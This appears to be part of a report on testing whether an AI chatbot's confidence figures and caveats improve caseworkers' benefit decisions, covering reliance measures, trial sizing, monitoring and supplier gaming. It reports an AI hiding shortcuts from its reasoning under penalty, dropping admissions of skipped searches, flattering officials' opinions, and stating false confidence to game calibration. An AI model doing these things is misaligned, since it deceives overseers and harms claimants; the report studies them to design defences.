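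A model can also become vague. When Band and colleagues had their model write biographies, its claims were more accurate than those of the model trained on factual accuracy, which they attribute partly to a larger share of less precise claims. "The fares may be deductible in some circumstances" is almost certainly true, but too vague for the caseworker to act on. Scoring the reader's forecast about this client, rather than the truth of each sentence, would expose the problem.

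Training a model to give routine caveats may affect more than its wording. Askell and colleagues warn that if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, it might generalise this into caring more about protecting itself than about the person. They present this as a risk, not an experimental result. A model trained to end every reply with "consult your supervisor" could similarly start handing off questions it could have answered.

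The model may also tell officials what they want to hear. A caseworker who writes "This claim looks fraudulent to me, do you agree?" has added an opinion but no evidence. The developer can train on pairs of messages that contain the same file and opposite opinions, and penalise any difference in the answer or its confidence. If the caseworker adds a fact, such as a second employer's payslip, the confidence should change.

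The official's rank should not change how a model describes its reliability either. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, partly out of politeness. A model that learned this habit from human writing might soften a correction to a judge that it would state plainly to a clerk. In the mental health audit, models gave fewer caveats to people who sounded like professionals, so a model might also hedge too little with a senior official. Sending a model the same case with different job titles would reveal either error.

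The hardest problem to detect is a self-description that improves while the behaviour it describes gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts to a high score also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

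Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The statements officials see are final answers, so the result may not apply to them directly, but the incentive would be similar. Suppose reviewers mark down a research tool whenever it writes "I did not search the local rules". The tool can recover the points by searching the local rules or, more easily, by dropping the sentence. If it drops the sentence, a clerk would see no warning and have no reason to look up the local deadline.

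The developer can prevent this by checking the statement against the software's log. The model would receive one penalty for skipping a search and a second for failing to admit it. It would then score best by searching, and next best by admitting that it hadn't. A log can show which documents a model opened but not whether it relied on them, so to check a claim such as "I based this on paragraph 18", the developer could remove or alter the paragraph and see whether the answer changes.

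## Testing whether a self-description improves decisions

A statement can match the software's log and still not help the clerk who reads it. The clerk may misunderstand it, have no time to act on it, or act on it for a month and then stop noticing it. An agency can test for each of these problems.

| Question | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true of the model? | Compare it with graded answers to local cases | Whether anyone understands it |
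| Do officials understand it? | Ask how many of ten such answers are right, or which fact is missing | Whether they act on it when busy |
| Do their decisions improve? | Run a randomised trial on cases with known answers | Whether the effect lasts |
| Does the effect last? | Introduce it in offices at random dates and audit real cases | Mistakes that the auditors also make |

A statement can pass one test and fail the next. The *Loomis* warnings, for example, changed jurors' risk estimates but not their bail decisions. Each test costs more than the one above it, so an agency should run them in this order. If answers marked 60% are right as often as answers marked 95%, the agency has no reason to test the display on staff.

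### Measures of reliance

Three figures describe how officials use advice:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

difference = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

Suppose a caseworker sees 80 right answers and follows 64 (80%), and sees 20 wrong answers and follows 10 (50%). The over-reliance rate is 50%, the under-reliance rate is 20%, and the difference between the rates of following right and wrong answers is 30 points. If a disclaimer lowered both follow rates by ten points, over-reliance would improve but the difference would still be 30 points. Someone who follows every answer has a difference of zero.

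In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot had only a small advantage in persuading people when it was right. It persuaded participants who initially disagreed with it 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for a wrong one. The researchers estimate that the gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. A trial should therefore report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

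Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't help a client if the caseworker replaces it with another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore count how often people both reject a wrong answer and find the right one. In their visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's written explanations accepted 84% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 76% and corrected 38%. Overall accuracy was similar, at about 57% and 60%, so measuring only accuracy would have missed this contrast, though the contrast was not statistically significant.

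Many researchers ask people to answer before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the person's first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. But committing to an answer first changes how people treat advice. A trial meant to resemble a normal office should therefore show the chatbot's answer immediately. It can use a separate group without a chatbot to find out what caseworkers already know.

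These rates treat all mistakes as equal. If a wrongful denial costs *k* times as much as a wrongful grant, the expected loss per decision is

*L* = *k* × *P*(wrongful denial) + *P*(wrongful grant)

Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, one display leads to 40 wrongful denials and 40 wrongful grants, and another leads to 20 wrongful denials and 70 wrongful grants. The second display produces more errors (90 rather than 80). But if a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful grant, the second display's loss is 130 and the first's is 160. The second display has the lower loss whenever *k*, the weight of a wrongful denial relative to a wrongful grant, is above 1.5.

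Officials may never agree on *k*. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use a similar formula for bail decisions, get around this problem by calculating the range of values for which the evidence favours using the tool. An agency could publish that range and let its managers debate whether their own value of *k* falls inside it.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Asking officials how far they trust a system costs much less than running a trial. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness. The reviewers argue that these ratings don't show whether people rely on the right answers, since someone may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

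Ratings also predict people's behavior only weakly. In Sun's thesis, trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Confidence can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when participants saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they read or saw its explanation. Their confidence increased only after the explanation.

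A better approach is to work out where the lost accuracy comes from. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the loss from following too many or too few of the AI's answers from the loss from following the wrong ones. Suppose a caseworker and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions, and on each question one of them is right. The chatbot quotes a rule in 50 of its answers, and 45 of those are right. It quotes nothing in the other 50, and 15 of those are right.

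| What the caseworker does | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Follows the chatbot every time | 60 |
| Follows the 50 answers with a quoted rule and no others | 80 |
| Follows the 50 answers with a quoted rule and 10 others | 76 |
| Follows 35 answers with a quoted rule and 25 others | 58 |

The caseworker in the last row scores 22 points below the best possible 80. Guo and colleagues call four of these points reliance loss, which comes from following 60 answers instead of 50. The other 18 are discrimination loss, because the caseworker didn't choose the best 60 answers to follow. The researchers divide both figures by 20, the most that anyone could gain over always following the chatbot. A message that only lowered trust could recover few of the 22 points.

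Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment with law school admission questions. The researchers who ran that experiment had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Their scores fell short mostly because they followed it on the wrong questions. The best possible score is hard to estimate when every question is a different text, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

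The same approach can show whether a trial is worth running. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a signal's value as the loss it could prevent if people used it optimally, and stresses its value in combination with what the person already knows. If a flag mostly marks mistakes that caseworkers would notice anyway, even perfect use of it would improve decisions little.

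### A trial with serving caseworkers

The agency would recruit caseworkers from several offices and randomly assign them to four groups. Each caseworker would decide 40 cases. The chatbot's answer would be right in 30 and wrong in 10. Everyone would see the same answers, and only the chatbot's self-description would differ between groups.

| Group | What appears below "The fares are deductible" |
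|---|---|
| No self-description | Nothing |
| Disclaimer | "This system can make mistakes" |
| Confidence figure | "60% confident" |
| Missing facts and sources | "The file doesn't show whether the client is 60 or over or disabled", with the manual's paragraph on medical deductions |

Experts would decide the correct response to each case in advance. In the taxi case, the correct response would be to ask the client, so caseworkers need a button for that as well as for "deductible" and "not deductible". They should have the manual and as much time as they would get at work. They should not find out which decisions were right until the end, because they would otherwise learn things about the chatbot that they don't learn on the job.

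The statements must come from the real system, unlike the hedges that worked in the puzzle-game experiment, which came from researchers who already knew the answers. The agency should also draw the wrong answers at random from the chatbot's actual mistakes. If all ten wrong answers involved a missing fact, the group that sees missing facts would have an unfair advantage.

The cases should include some that caseworkers handle better than the chatbot. Guo and colleagues found that in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgement. The experiment was therefore of little use for learning when to override an AI.

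This design has two weaknesses. If the last group does best, the agency won't know whether the missing facts or the sources helped. Also, a quarter of the trial's answers are wrong, which is more than caseworkers would see from a chatbot that is 85% accurate. People are more likely to miss what they're searching for when it is rare, so caseworkers would probably catch a smaller share of mistakes at work than in the trial.

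### How many caseworkers the trial needs

Suppose that caseworkers without a self-description follow 50% of wrong answers, and that the agency wants to detect a fall to 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, known as 80% power. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent decisions per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384

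A slightly more exact formula gives 388, or about 390.

But ten decisions by one person are not independent. Some caseworkers follow almost everything and others almost nothing, so ten decisions by one caseworker are less informative than one decision each by ten caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues found this sort of personal tendency in Los Angeles. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the agency must multiply the number of decisions by

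1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The test therefore needs 388 × 2.8 ≈ 1,086 decisions per group. At ten wrong answers per person, that is about 109 caseworkers per group, or 436 in total, compared with 125 in the Los Angeles experiment.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that the agency should check in a pilot. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Caseworkers per group |
|---|---|
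| None | 109 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 74 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 179 |
| 20 wrong answers each instead of 10 | 93 |
| A fall from 50% to 45% | 438 |
| A stricter threshold, because three groups are compared with the first | 145 |

Doubling the number of wrong answers reduces the caseworkers needed per group by only 16, so recruiting more people is better than giving each a longer test. The row with the smaller effect is the most worrying, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges and found that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Inattention would shrink the effect further. In Los Angeles, 37% of caseworkers failed an attention check. If that share ignored the self-descriptions and the rest improved by ten points, the average improvement would be about six points.

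A trial of this size could also miss serious harm. Suppose caseworkers normally reject 27% of right answers. With 109 caseworkers per group, 30 right answers each and the same correlation, the trial would reliably detect a rise in that rate only if it were about eight percentage points or more. In 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, a ten-point drop in how often caseworkers follow wrong answers would prevent at most 2.5 mistakes, while an eight-point rise in how often they reject right answers would add six. A self-description could therefore appear to succeed by reducing over-reliance while making decisions worse overall.

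A rise of about three points would be enough to cancel the benefit, and detecting it would take more than 600 caseworkers per group. The agency could reduce that number by having every caseworker start with a round of cases without a self-description, then adjusting the results for each person's usual behaviour. It should at least report the range of harm that the trial can't rule out.

### What the trial leaves out

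A one-morning trial can't show whether people stop noticing a self-description after months of use. The Intercept (2020) reports that Kentucky's risk scores initially raised releases without bail by 13 points, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced judges' sentences for serious crimes but that judges seemed to use them less over time.

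To test whether an effect lasts, the agency could switch on the self-description in a few randomly chosen offices each month and audit cases for a year. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomised individual hearings, which assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the next. That is unlikely here, because a caseworker who learns from Monday's warnings that the chatbot is weak on self-employment will remember this on Tuesday, even if the warning is switched off.

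Randomising offices also shows how workload and supervisors affect decisions. A caseworker with 30 people waiting may skip a check that seemed easy in the trial. A supervisor who demands a written reason for every departure from the chatbot's answer will discourage departures, regardless of the advice on screen, while one who blames staff for the chatbot's mistakes may encourage them.

The average can hide harm to some claimants. If one in ten cases involves a disabled client under 60, each caseworker in the trial would see about one wrong answer about such a client. Each group would then make only 109 of these decisions, far fewer than the 388 needed to detect a ten-point change. The agency should include extra cases from groups for whom the chatbot makes more errors, and give those cases less weight when it calculates the average. It could also vary the client's name while keeping the facts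 the same, to see whether caseworkers use a warning as a reason to deny some people more often than others.

Finally, the trial tests only one version of the model. The supplier may have replaced that version by the time the agency has recruited 436 caseworkers and analysed the results.

### Monitoring in service

Airports have long checked whether staff notice rare problems by using software that projects images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real bags. The software tells screeners immediately afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require these images, and that airports use them to identify screeners who miss too many of them. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

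An agency could similarly add test cases to caseworkers' queues, each with an answer the agency knows to be right or wrong. The cases should be invented, so that no client receives a wrong answer, and staff should be told about the practice. If 100 caseworkers were each shown two wrong answers a month, the agency could estimate the over-reliance rate to within about eight percentage points.

The test cases might also make caseworkers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with a known T and feedback helped students find more of the other Ts without increasing false alarms. A second experiment had two kinds of target, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added displays.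 If the same is true of casework, planting invented citations would do little to help caseworkers notice a missing age, so the planted mistakes should resemble the chatbot's real ones.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose caseworkers override the chatbot on 20% of questions, and a rule change then lowers its accuracy from 85% to 75%. If the override rate stays at 20%, it won't show that more wrong answers are getting through. A rate close to zero is a clearer warning, because it suggests that people have stopped checking.

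Appeals come months later and only from some of the people who were wrongly refused, and nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. The agency therefore needs experts to re-decide a random sample of closed cases, including grants and cases in which the caseworker agreed with the chatbot. This is the only one of these checks that provides both rates in the expected-loss formula.

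After any change to the model, its instructions, the manual or the search software, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose that in 200 cases, the new version corrects eight old mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Accuracy has fallen by six points, which is unlikely to be chance. An expert can read the 28 changed answers in a day or two. The agency should also recheck the confidence figures, because caseworkers who have learned that "90%" is reliable will be slow to notice if it no longer is.

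### How suppliers can game the tests

A supplier that wants to sell a chatbot has reasons to choose a flattering test. The chatbot in the earlier example answers 92% of wage questions correctly, but only 64% of self-employment questions. If 90% of the test questions are about wages, it scores 89%. The supplier can then display "89%" beside every answer, and the chatbot will look perfectly calibrated on that test. In the office where 60% of the questions are about self-employment, the displayed figure is 14 points too high.

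A system can also get a lower expected calibration error by giving every answer the same average probability than by stating the true probabilities, as *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows. Suppose the true probabilities all differ, lie between 33% and 67%, and average 50%. If a system states them exactly, each figure is compared with a single answer that is either right or wrong, so the measured gap is always at least 33 points. A system that always states 50% has an error close to zero in a large sample. Grouping similar figures reduces the problem but doesn't remove the incentive to state the average instead of the true probabilities.

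*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes another trick, in which a system states 75% confidence in an answer it is certain of. When that answer proves correct, it raises the measured accuracy of all the system's 75% answers, so the others look more reliable than they are.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that honest forecasts minimise on average. It splits the answers into those above and below a confidence threshold, squares the total error on each side and averages the result over all possible thresholds:

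error = average over *q* of [(Σ (*r* − *y*) for *r* < *q*)² + (Σ (*r* − *y*) for *r* ≥ *q*)²] ÷ *T*²

Here *r* is the stated confidence, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the threshold and *T* is the number of answers. The measure removes the reward for hedging, but a system that always states its average accuracy still scores close to zero in a large sample. An agency therefore also needs the AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

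| What the supplier does | Score that looks good | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses easy cases | Accuracy and calibration | A random sample of the agency's own cases |
| States the same confidence everywhere | Calibration | AUROC |
| Warns about every answer | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate and the difference |
| Defers on every hard case | Accuracy on the answers it gives | Share of complete files on which it defers |
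| Writes vaguely | Share of true sentences | Asking caseworkers what they would do next |
| Adds a display that people like | Trust ratings | The trial with caseworkers |
| Trains on the test cases | All scores on those cases | New cases that the supplier hasn't seen |

The agency should select the test cases itself after the supplier has finalized the version it is offering, and keep some of them secret for testing the next version. Before testing, it should write the required scores into the contract, including the maximum share of correct answers that caseworkers may reject. Otherwise the supplier can wait for the results and advertise whichever measure came out best.
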